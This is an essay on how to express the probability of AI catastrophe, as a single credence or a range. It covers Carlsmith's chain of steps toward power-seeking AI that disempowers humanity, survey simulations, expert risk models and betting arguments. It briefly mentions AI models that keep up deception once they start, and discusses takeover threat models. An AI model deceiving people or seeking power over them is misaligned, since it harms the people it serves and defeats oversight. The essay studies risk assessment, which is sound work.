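# Should catastrophic AI risk be stated as a single probability or as a range?

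## What a probability of AI catastrophe is, and what a range can mean

People who build and study artificial intelligence often state the danger they see in it as a probability. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

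P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Some philosophers and risk analysts object to stating this probability as a single number. They argue that because nothing like this has ever happened, the evidence supports at most a range of probabilities. But a range can mean several different things, and most of them are compatible with having a single probability.

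### Credence, and events that happen at most once

A doctor who puts the risk of a side effect at 3% can usually point to a count of how many patients took the drug and how many fell ill. There is no such count for AI catastrophe, meaning a disaster caused by AI on whatever scale a given source defines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that there is also no standard method for calculating p(doom). Each estimate reflects one person's view of how fast AI will advance, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond.

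Amodei's 25% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Credence is classically defined through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out Bruno de Finetti's definition, in which your credence in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 25% in AI catastrophe regards 25 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens.

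Bets on catastrophe are awkward because the winner may not be able to use the money. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to define a credence as the price a person regards as fair, whether or not any money changes hands. But de Finetti's definition also assumes that each person has exactly one such price. Someone offered a ticket that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens might be willing to buy it at 5 cents and sell it at 20, but refuse to trade at any price in between. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that person is making a mistake.

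The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that probability can also measure how strongly the present evidence supports a hypothesis, regardless of what anybody believes or how often anything occurs. If he is right, a person's p(doom) can be wrong, not merely different from other people's. Critics who complain that the evidence does not support a single number rely on some standard of this kind. However, Williamson gives no method for computing such probabilities and resists the demand for one.

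### Randomness and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to explain the critics' unease. You have seen only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

Three answers are defensible, depending on the exact question. You know that one of the die's six sides has a star, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6. Two sides are certainly blank, so it could be as high as 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, a third of which have stars, it is 1/3. Risk analysts call the randomness of the roll "aleatoric" uncertainty and your ignorance of the hidden sides "epistemic" uncertainty. Learning more about how dice tumble won't reduce the epistemic uncertainty.

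A credence can cover both randomness and ignorance, though Lohn concludes that probability is a good tool for the first and a poor one for the second. If each hidden side is given a one-in-three chance of having a star, the overall probability of a star is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/3. But the one-in-three is an assumption. If each hidden side is given an even chance instead, the answer rises to 5/12, about 42%, with no change in the evidence. The more sides are hidden, the more the single number depends on what is assumed about them.

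Lohn argues that, for AI, what hasn't been observed outweighs what has. Researchers may have evidence that a model, once it has begun to deceive, keeps up the deception 85% of the time. That frequency is useful, but they still wouldn't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

### An outcome and a date

Readers can't judge whether 25% is too high or too precise without knowing which event it refers to. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" but named no outcome or date. He gave the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves out a merely disappointing future, so either "really badly" covers a wide range of outcomes or the figures are loose. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the bad outcome as a "society-ending disaster", which he had not said. In 2023,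 he had put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023). He didn't define the event in either case, so readers can't tell from the two figures whether he grew more worried in the two years between them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent loss of human control over the future, and extinction as existential catastrophes. The probability that at least one of these happens can't be lower than the probability of extinction alone over the same period. In one podcast interview, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave "something like a 10-20% chance" of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and perhaps a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the larger figure in its headline. The two figures are consistent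 if "doom" includes more outcomes than such a takeover. The 50/50 figure also covers a period that starts when AI reaches human level, rather than on a fixed date.

Hubinger's statement is much better in this respect, because it specifies both the outcome, the death of all humans, and the period, ten years. It concerns systems that do not exist yet; he called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later restates his claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". That shortens the period from ten years to about four, and a person can consistently believe the ten-year claim while rejecting the four-year one.

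### Five things that "5% to 20%" can mean

Suppose the outcome and the date are fixed, and a headline puts the probability at "5% to 20%". What has the headline writer found?

A range may mean only that people disagree. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The range "0.1% to 25%" then describes two groups, each of which had a single figure. Readers have to decide what to make of such a spread, but disagreement between two people does not by itself oblige either of them to give up their number.

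A range can also be the error interval of a model's output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from four inputs:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that an AI which has taken over is misaligned, and p₄ that an aligned one still cannot be corrected. With 0.8 for p₁, 0.5 for p₃ and 0.25 for p₄ (invented values, chosen for easy arithmetic), the formula reduces to half of p₂. If p₂ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the output ranges from 5% to 20%. A modeller who on balance expects p₂ to be 0.2 has a credence of 10%, and the interval reflects how far off that input might be.

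Someone can also have a probability distribution over the probability. Suppose a researcher gives two-thirds credence to alignment being fairly easy, in which case she puts catastrophe at 5%, and one-third to its being hard, in which case she puts it at 20%. Her overall credence in catastrophe is 2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 20% = 10%. The 5% and the 20% are the credences she would have if she knew how hard alignment was, so the example doesn't require a hidden physical chance of catastrophe. Daniel Lassiter, a linguist at Stanford, defends layered models of this sort as a way to represent imprecision, and they still use a single probability measure.

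Someone who says "10%, but I could easily end up at 5% or 20%" has a credence of 10%. The spread describes that credence's resilience, which is how little it would move if new evidence arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the idea with two coins. You have watched one land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you know nothing about the other. Your credence in heads may be 50% for both, but on Laplace's rule for learning from repeated trials, seeing heads on the next toss raises it to about 50.5% for the familiar coin and to 67% for the unfamiliar one. The 10% credence is like the one about the unfamiliar coin, because new evidence could easily move it a lot.

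A researcher can instead hold a set of probabilities, running from 5% to 20%, and decline to choose among them because the evidence doesn't favor any one of them. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and who together represent one person's state of mind. An urn of a hundred balls, ten of them red, can be used to tell this researcher from the one with a distribution. Each is asked whether AI catastrophe is more likely than drawing a red ball, less likely, or exactly as likely. The researcher with the distribution answers "exactly as likely". The researcher with the set answers "none of these", and would say the same if the urn held eleven or twelve red balls.

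DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, takes pains to say what this attitude is not. It is not a wider confidence interval, or a shaky credence that more thought would steady, or a general distrust of exact numbers. It is suspension of judgment. The obvious reply is that the holder could put weights on the members of the set and average them, which would turn the set back into a distribution with a single number at the end. DiGiovanni answers that the holder has no more reason to pick one set of weights than another, and that even equal weighting is less neutral than it looks. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and you know nothing about the probability of either, so that each could be anything from 0 to 1. The product could also be anything from 0 to 1, and its midpoint is 50%. Take the midpoint of each step first and multiply, and you get 25%. Both procedures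 "split the difference". (One might retort that the ends of the range are arbitrary too: why 5% and not 4%? DiGiovanni grants this, and claims only that a set involves less arbitrariness than a point.)

Finally, a range may only hedge someone's report of a single credence. DiGiovanni's example is a person who believes that AI doom is 40% likely, feels unsure of the figure, and wonders whether to say "35% to 45%". Decades ago, the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished this case, in which a person has a definite credence but fails to identify or express it exactly, from the previous one, in which the person has no definite credence. The range conflicts with holding one number only in the previous case, where it represents a set of probabilities.

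Published ranges seldom come with enough detail to show what kind of range they are. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That could be a rounded way of saying 15%, a distribution, or a refusal to choose a single number. Hubinger's ">10%" is similarly ambiguous. He may have 15% in mind without saying so, or he may have only a lower bound.

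### Expected value

The distinction matters when someone has to act. The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a catastrophe has a value of −100, and a safety measure that would certainly prevent it has a value of −8. At a 10% credence in catastrophe, doing nothing has an expected value of 0.10 × (−100) + 0.90 × 0 = −10, so the measure is the better option.

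The researcher who was unsure whether alignment is "easy" or "hard" makes the same decision, because her distribution averages 10% and only the average enters this calculation. The spread of her distribution matters when she decides whether to find out more first. If she could learn how hard alignment is before deciding, she would skip the measure in the easy case (−5) and adopt it in the hard one (−8), for an expected value of −6. Learning this is therefore worth up to 2 units to her.

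The researcher with the set can't decide using the rule alone. Doing nothing is better by 3 units at 5%, but the measure is better by 12 at 20%. Because she has declined to say which probability is hers or how to weigh them, she needs a further rule or some other reason for choosing.

### What to believe and what to report

Most of the public argument mixes the question of what a person should believe about AI catastrophe, given the evidence, with the question of what that person should tell other people. DiGiovanni's essay is about belief and explicitly sets communication aside. Lohn's brief criticizes probability, but it is mostly about communication. He writes that accuracy "is not the primary reason to move away from probability", and he wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities while also asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

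What someone reports can be more or less precise than what they believe. Axios observes that inside an AI lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so a person who states a single number may have a much vaguer belief. Some people suspect that the reverse also happens. In 2017 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at "between 1% and 10%". A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that most specialists privately put the risk above 10%, and that readers anchor on the lowest figure in a range. The commenter's evidence was private correspondence, which is weak, and 80,000 Hours may well have believed its own range. But the complaint is about reporting, so its merit doesn't depend on which theory of belief is right. Similarly, if "25%"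 misleads the public, that gives Amodei a reason to speak differently, but not to stop believing it.

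## How estimates of AI catastrophe are made

Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's ">10%" are direct judgments. Each man weighed what he knew and named a figure, so a reader who disagrees has no calculation to check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such figures too unreliable to guide policy. Other forecasters show more of their reasoning. They split the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, or they build a risk model and run it thousands of times. The inputs are still judgments, but a critic can point to the one that looks wrong.

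### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of steps is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and has since moved to Anthropic. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see how to gain power over people. He asked how likely it is that such systems, pursuing goals nobody intended, will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

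He broke this into six claims and gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so he could multiply the probabilities without treating the claims as independent. For example, if alignment is hard, misaligned systems are more likely to cause trouble, and the later figures should already include that effect. The table gives his original figures, along with versions in which each is ten percentage points lower or higher (the last is capped at 100%).

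| Claim, assuming the ones above it | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
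| Their power grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.7% |

A ten-point difference is small enough that few people could explain why the chance that alignment is "much harder" should be 40% rather than 50%. Yet shifting all six probabilities up rather than down makes the result almost eight times higher. When Carlsmith tried his own low-end and high-end inputs, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. Six equal steps of 46% would give roughly 1%, and six of 86% would give roughly 40%.

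These extremes require every input to be wrong in the same direction. Drawing the inputs at random from distributions narrows the range a little, as Carlsmith noted, but it can miss the possibility that the errors are correlated. A year after writing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. He doesn't appear to have published new figures for the six steps, so readers can't tell which of them he revised.

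### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Almost any event looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. Critics of Carlsmith's method suspect that people avoid answers like 98%, even when a step is nearly certain given the earlier ones, and that these underestimates compound. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report and agreed that the risk is at least 5%, but called 5% "much too low".

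Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, complained about the direction of the question. Carlsmith lists what must happen for humanity to fail. One could instead list what must happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that takes five achievements, each with a 90% chance given the ones before. All five succeed with a probability of 59%, which leaves 41% for not getting there. Shying away from 98% now makes the risk look larger instead of smaller. (Not getting there isn't quite the same as catastrophe, since people might muddle along for a long time in between.)

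The chain also leaves out some routes to disaster, such as people using AI to do terrible things, which Carlsmith deliberately excluded. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, called his 5% a lower bound because the six claims add a fair number of assumptions and a catastrophe could happen without them. Those other routes do add to the total risk, but 5% is a lower bound only if the six figures are accurate. Someone who thinks 40% is far too high for the disempowerment step can accept every missing route and still end up below 5%.

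Carlsmith replied, in a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that not breaking a claim into steps has its own danger, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once. He also restated the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. If the number of premises were lowering the estimate, halving it should have raised the estimate. However, he admitted that this was not much protection against bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

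The wording of the steps matters as much as their number. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a chain closely related to Carlsmith's. Carlsmith requires aligned systems to be much harder to build than misaligned ones, while the review requires only that some capable systems develop misaligned goals. A person could reasonably give 40% to the first claim and 90% to the second. The probabilities for the review's later steps would then have to be lower, because misaligned systems would be common even in worlds where alignment is fairly easy and people catch most of the failures.

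A survey offers some evidence about the size of the bias. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk a series of questions modelled on Carlsmith's steps. Bates also asked them directly for the probability that an out-of-control AGI (an AI with roughly human-level general abilities) causes a catastrophe, given that someone invents one. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers to the six steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

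Multiplying the steps did give lower answers than asking directly, by a fifth to a quarter, but shifting every step by ten points changes the answer much more. The survey can't show which answer is better. Respondents may have been reluctant to give high probabilities for the steps, or when answering directly they may have overlooked how much has to go wrong.

### Simulating the disagreement

The usual calculation uses one number for each step, as if the forecaster knew it exactly. Bates, who has a background in health economics, instead used the survey answers in a simulation. It picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same technique in 2018 to argue that the absence of visible aliens is less puzzling than it seems, because the average number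 of civilisations can be high even if there is a large chance that there are none.

Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, and more than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, because a high answer can't make up for a very low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that. But in about 5% of the simulated worlds, the risk was 50% or more.

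The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of the odds, which the many tiny values pull down sharply. The arithmetic mean across the same worlds is about 9.6%. Which average should a person use as their probability?

A commenter on the essay replied with an example. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. Before the first toss, the correct probability that the chosen coin will land heads is the arithmetic mean, 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, even though neither biased coin has a 50% chance of heads.

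Because this example is symmetrical, the geometric mean of the odds also gives 50%. The two averages differ in a lopsided version. You win $80 if two coins both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 98% or 2% of the time, and you think these equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 49% or 1%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and at that probability you would expect to lose about $11 and would turn the bet down. That would be a mistake, because if you played many times, with a new second coin each time, you would win about $5 per game on average.

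For one person making one decision, the simulation can't turn a moderate risk into a small one. When the draws for the steps are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, which you can calculate without a simulation.

The distribution matters when you can find out more before deciding, as it did for the researcher who was unsure how hard alignment is. If you could examine the second coin first, you would play only when it was the good one, and the game would be worth $14.50 instead of $5. Bates similarly concluded that funders should spend far more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, which implies that the distribution deserves more attention than any average of it.

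Drawing each step's probability from a different person causes another problem. If Aida gives 10% to each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%, her estimate of the overall risk is one in a million and his is 94%, so the mean is 47%. Choosing between their answers at random for each step lowers the mean to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Most of the resulting combinations use Aida's low estimates for some steps and Bjorn's high estimates for others, which matches neither person's view.

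Bates's respondents were less extreme, but keeping each person's six answers together still raises the survey's arithmetic mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%. This happens because someone who has misjudged one step has probably misjudged the others in the same direction. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities don't correct for that, since they only account for how one event makes another more likely.

### Risk models built with experts

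In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, published a more elaborate procedure with several collaborators. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take their methods from industries such as nuclear power. They begin by choosing a set of representative scenarios, for example a criminal group attacking a small company with ransomware. They then express the yearly harm from each one as a product:

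expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers break the probability of success into steps, such as getting into the network and then running malicious code on it. They first estimate all of these quantities for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, using incident reports and historical frequencies where they can. Next they choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems, and ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, they combine the answers by simulation.

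Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two extremes. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. The researchers fit a curve to each answer and repeatedly draw values from the curves, taking all the values in each run from a single expert.

The resulting intervals cover an expert's uncertainty about an average within the model, not the variation from one attack to the next. An expert might be confident that the average attack costs between $1 million and $2 million while knowing that a single attack could cost $1 billion. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates the total when rare, enormous losses make up much of the harm, and such losses are the only kind at issue in AI catastrophe. They advise modelling those losses separately.

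So far the procedure has produced figures only for cybercrime and other hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and measures the harm in dollars. Nine human experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model to play a panel of cybersecurity specialists.

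These simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones. Where the original interval had a long tail of large values, the language model often replaced it with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowered the average. This partly explains why two of the nine models give the odd result that current AI makes attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and recommend using the results for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps most.

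They also tested their review process by changing three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewriting the reasons to match, and sending it to a cybersecurity expert with a warning that some values might be false. He objected to all three altered values. So a specialist can catch a gross error about ransomware, where there have been many real cases, but nobody has comparable experience of AI takeovers. The researchers believe their method would extend to loss of control over AI, but those estimates could not start from a world without AI.

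### Errors in the inputs and errors in the model

Every range so far, including Carlsmith's 1% to 40% and the SaferAI intervals, comes from varying the inputs to a fixed model. Analysts call uncertainty about those inputs parameter uncertainty. Model uncertainty is the possibility that the model itself is wrong, for example because it leaves out a route to disaster or treats two failures as unrelated when they have the same cause.

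Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term to cover everything that a model omits. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. Suppose, for example, that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe by routes that Carlsmith's chain doesn't cover, independent of the ones it does. The total is then 1 − (1 − 0.051) × (1 − 0.05), or 9.8%, nearly double his figure. Better estimates of his six inputs would not account for these other routes.

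Nuclear engineers have faced this problem too. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of severe accidents at American nuclear power plants. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, which the SaferAI researchers also draw on. Fault trees work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees work forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences.

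The study attached error bands to its results. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the commission that the error bands were much too narrow, and that the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group still thought the trees were a sound way to study reactor safety, and wanted the commission to use them more.

An error band can miss the true probability if the analyst overlooks a cause of failure. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each of which fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and an accident requires both to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of an accident is 1 in a million. If the analyst is unsure of the pumps and allows each a failure probability anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, the band for the accident runs from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 250,000. But if the analyst has overlooked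 the possibility of a fire, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and would disable both pumps, the true probability of an accident is about 25 times the top of the band.

AI forecasters have less to work with than the reactor analysts, who had engineering drawings and failure records for many of the parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that there is little historical data on AI, and that developers have no blueprint of a system's internal logic because training produces it without anyone designing it.

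In 1996 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, distinguished six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty:

- Level 0: identify a hazard, without estimating how likely it is.
- Level 1: describe the worst case.
- Level 2: describe a plausible upper bound, something bad but not absurdly unlikely.
- Level 3: give a best estimate.
- Level 4: give a full probability distribution over the possible losses, with ignorance and randomness merged into a single curve.
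- Level 5: give a family of such curves, to show how the distribution changes under different hypotheses about how the world works.

The higher levels cost more, and Paté-Cornell did not think every decision needs them. If a cheap precaution removes a hazard, level 0 may be enough.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, such as human extinction by a given date, the curve at level 4 becomes a single probability, like Carlsmith's 5%, and the family of curves at level 5 becomes a spread of probabilities. The two levels therefore correspond quite closely to the two sides of the dispute over AI. Bates's distribution looks like level 5, but a real level 5 analysis would need rival models, and all 5,000 of Bates's values come from one chain of steps. Bates searched for other chains with probabilities and found only Carlsmith's own and ten reviews of it, none of which changed the structure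 much.

Experts do not agree on what those models should look like. Jackson, Lohn and colleagues report that 22 experts at a workshop could not settle which structure suits which kind of AI risk. Most existing models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified", since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But modelling the connections is laborious, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45.

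The workshop also concluded that many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can help someone compare two precautions, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check models of AI catastrophe against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe have never happened.

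Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions. If the results agree, confidence in them should rise, and if they differ, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter. They also suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well in the past. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so the weights would have to come from direct judgment, like Amodei's 25%.

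## Arguments from betting and consistency for a single number

Because there is so little evidence for the inputs, a forecaster might prefer not to give a single probability of AI catastrophe. Some philosophers, who don't claim to know the correct figure, think this would be irrational however thin the evidence. They use bets to argue that people without single-number credences will make choices that are bad by their own standards.

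### The Dutch book

Suppose a woman will pay or accept 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens this century, and 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.05. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses 5 cents whatever happens. If her prices were 25 and 70 cents, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 95 cents and collect $1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

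A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone whose betting prices break the basic rules of probability. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that nobody can make one against prices that obey the rules. The argument needs both results, as Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments*, because a guaranteed loss is a reason to obey the rules only if obeying them avoids that loss.

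It's unclear why this should worry someone who never meets a bookmaker or who turns down every bet. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures people whose credences break the rules. The torture would give those people a practical reason to change their credences, but it wouldn't show that the credences were unreasonable.

A better answer starts from Ramsey's remark that such a person's choices would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The woman in the example pays $1.05 for a guaranteed dollar when it is sold as two tickets, though she would never pay that for a dollar bill. On this reading, her fault is that she values the same thing in two ways, and the loss is only a symptom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* accepts a version of this, but only by assuming that people's credences determine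 how they value bets. In his book *The Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), Richard Pettigrew redesigns the arguments to meet several objections and admits he has no response to another.

### Different prices for buying and selling

The person described earlier would buy the catastrophe ticket at 5 cents and sell it at 20, but not trade in between. To be consistent with those prices, she will buy the "no catastrophe" ticket for up to 80 cents and sell it for 95 cents or more. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets receives 85 cents and must pay out $1, while one who buys both from her pays $1.15 and collects $1, so either bookmaker loses 15 cents.

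No other combination of trades can guarantee her a loss either. Someone with a credence of 10% would also accept every trade she accepts, and the converse theorem guarantees that such a person can't be made to lose for certain. The Dutch book argument does rule out some pairs of ranges. If she were willing to pay 5 cents for one ticket and 97 for the other, buying both would lose her 2 cents for certain. But the argument gives her no reason to close the gap between 5 and 20. It yields a single number only if we assume that people buy and sell at the same price. De Finetti builds that assumption into his definition of credence, and Hájek also makes it at the outset.

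One way to enforce it is to make her name one price and let an opponent decide whether she buys or sells. She might then say 12 cents. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects that someone forced to name a number may have no reason for choosing it. Jon Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson mentioned earlier) prefers the single price, because someone who trades only on very favourable terms reveals little about what she believes. He has a point, since a gap between 5 and 20 cents could come from thin evidence, caution, or a suspicion that the other party knows more. That makes the gap a poor measure of her beliefs, but it doesn't show that she has a precise credence.

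### Savage's theorem and completeness

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences instead of prices. He defined an option as anything with an outcome for each way the world might turn out, and he set conditions on preferences among options. For example, if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you must prefer X to Z. If two options have the same outcome in some circumstance, that shared outcome must not affect your choice between them, a condition known as the sure-thing principle. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected value, with exactly one probability for each event.

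The urn of a hundred balls can also show how preferences yield a number. You can choose to win $100 if an AI catastrophe happens or $100 if you draw a red ball. (This assumes for now that the money would be equally useful either way.) If the urn has no red balls, you prefer the bet on catastrophe, and if all the balls are red, you prefer the urn. Your preference has to switch somewhere in between. If you prefer the catastrophe bet when the urn has nine red balls and the urn when it has eleven, your credence is between 9% and 11%. An urn with a million balls would narrow that range further.

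This works only if you have an answer for every urn. Savage required one through a condition called completeness, under which you must prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The researcher whose set runs from 5% to 20% violates completeness, because with ten red balls in the urn she would neither prefer one of the bets nor be indifferent.

The theory still works without completeness, but it gives a range instead of a single probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities, Kaplan's approach was essentially to fill in the missing preferences in every way the other conditions allow. Each way gives a single probability, and together these form a set, here from 5% to 20%. Adding completeness to the other conditions reduces the set to one number, but completeness alone is not enough. For example, people who follow the worst-case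 rule, choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest, can rank all their options but still have no single probability, because they break the sure-thing principle.

The case for completeness is that people have to act anyway. Ramsey thought that we bet all our lives, and going to the station is a bet that the train will run. In the earlier example, a safety measure costs 8 units and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. A government will either adopt it or not. By expected value, adopting it makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is at least 8%, and declining only if it is at most 8%. Over many such decisions, a consistent government would adopt every measure up to some cost and none above it, and that cutoff, as a share of the loss, would work as its probability.

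However, you can choose an option without preferring it. Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options, which means judging them equally good, from being undecided, which means having made no such judgment. If one option improves slightly, someone who was indifferent will now prefer it, but someone who was undecided may remain so, as with the extra red balls in the researcher's urn.

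Kaplan also denies that completeness is an ideal people should aim for even if they can't reach it. Elga, who defends precise credences, states the same idea before arguing against it: however many computers and brain upgrades someone is given, her evidence will be no more specific than before. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that rational beliefs need justification as well as consistency. When the available information can't justify a probability, they think it can be more rational to admit this than to behave as if one had a probability.

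These are good objections to inferring a belief from a choice. But someone who settles each undecided case as it comes could still make a bad combination of choices, and Elga based his argument on that possibility.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, starts with a case that favours ranges. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems odd to insist on a single number, such as 54%, for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and Elga grants that the natural answer is a range, such as 10% to 80%. He then offers two bets on some claim H, one immediately after the other.

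| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Accept only bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Accept both | win $5 | win $5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

You know in advance that you will be offered both bets, you care only about money, and your opinion about H won't change in the meantime. If your credence in H is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars, so you should accept it if p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, so you should accept it if p is above 40%. Every number is below 60% or above 40%, so anyone with a single credence has a reason to accept at least one bet.

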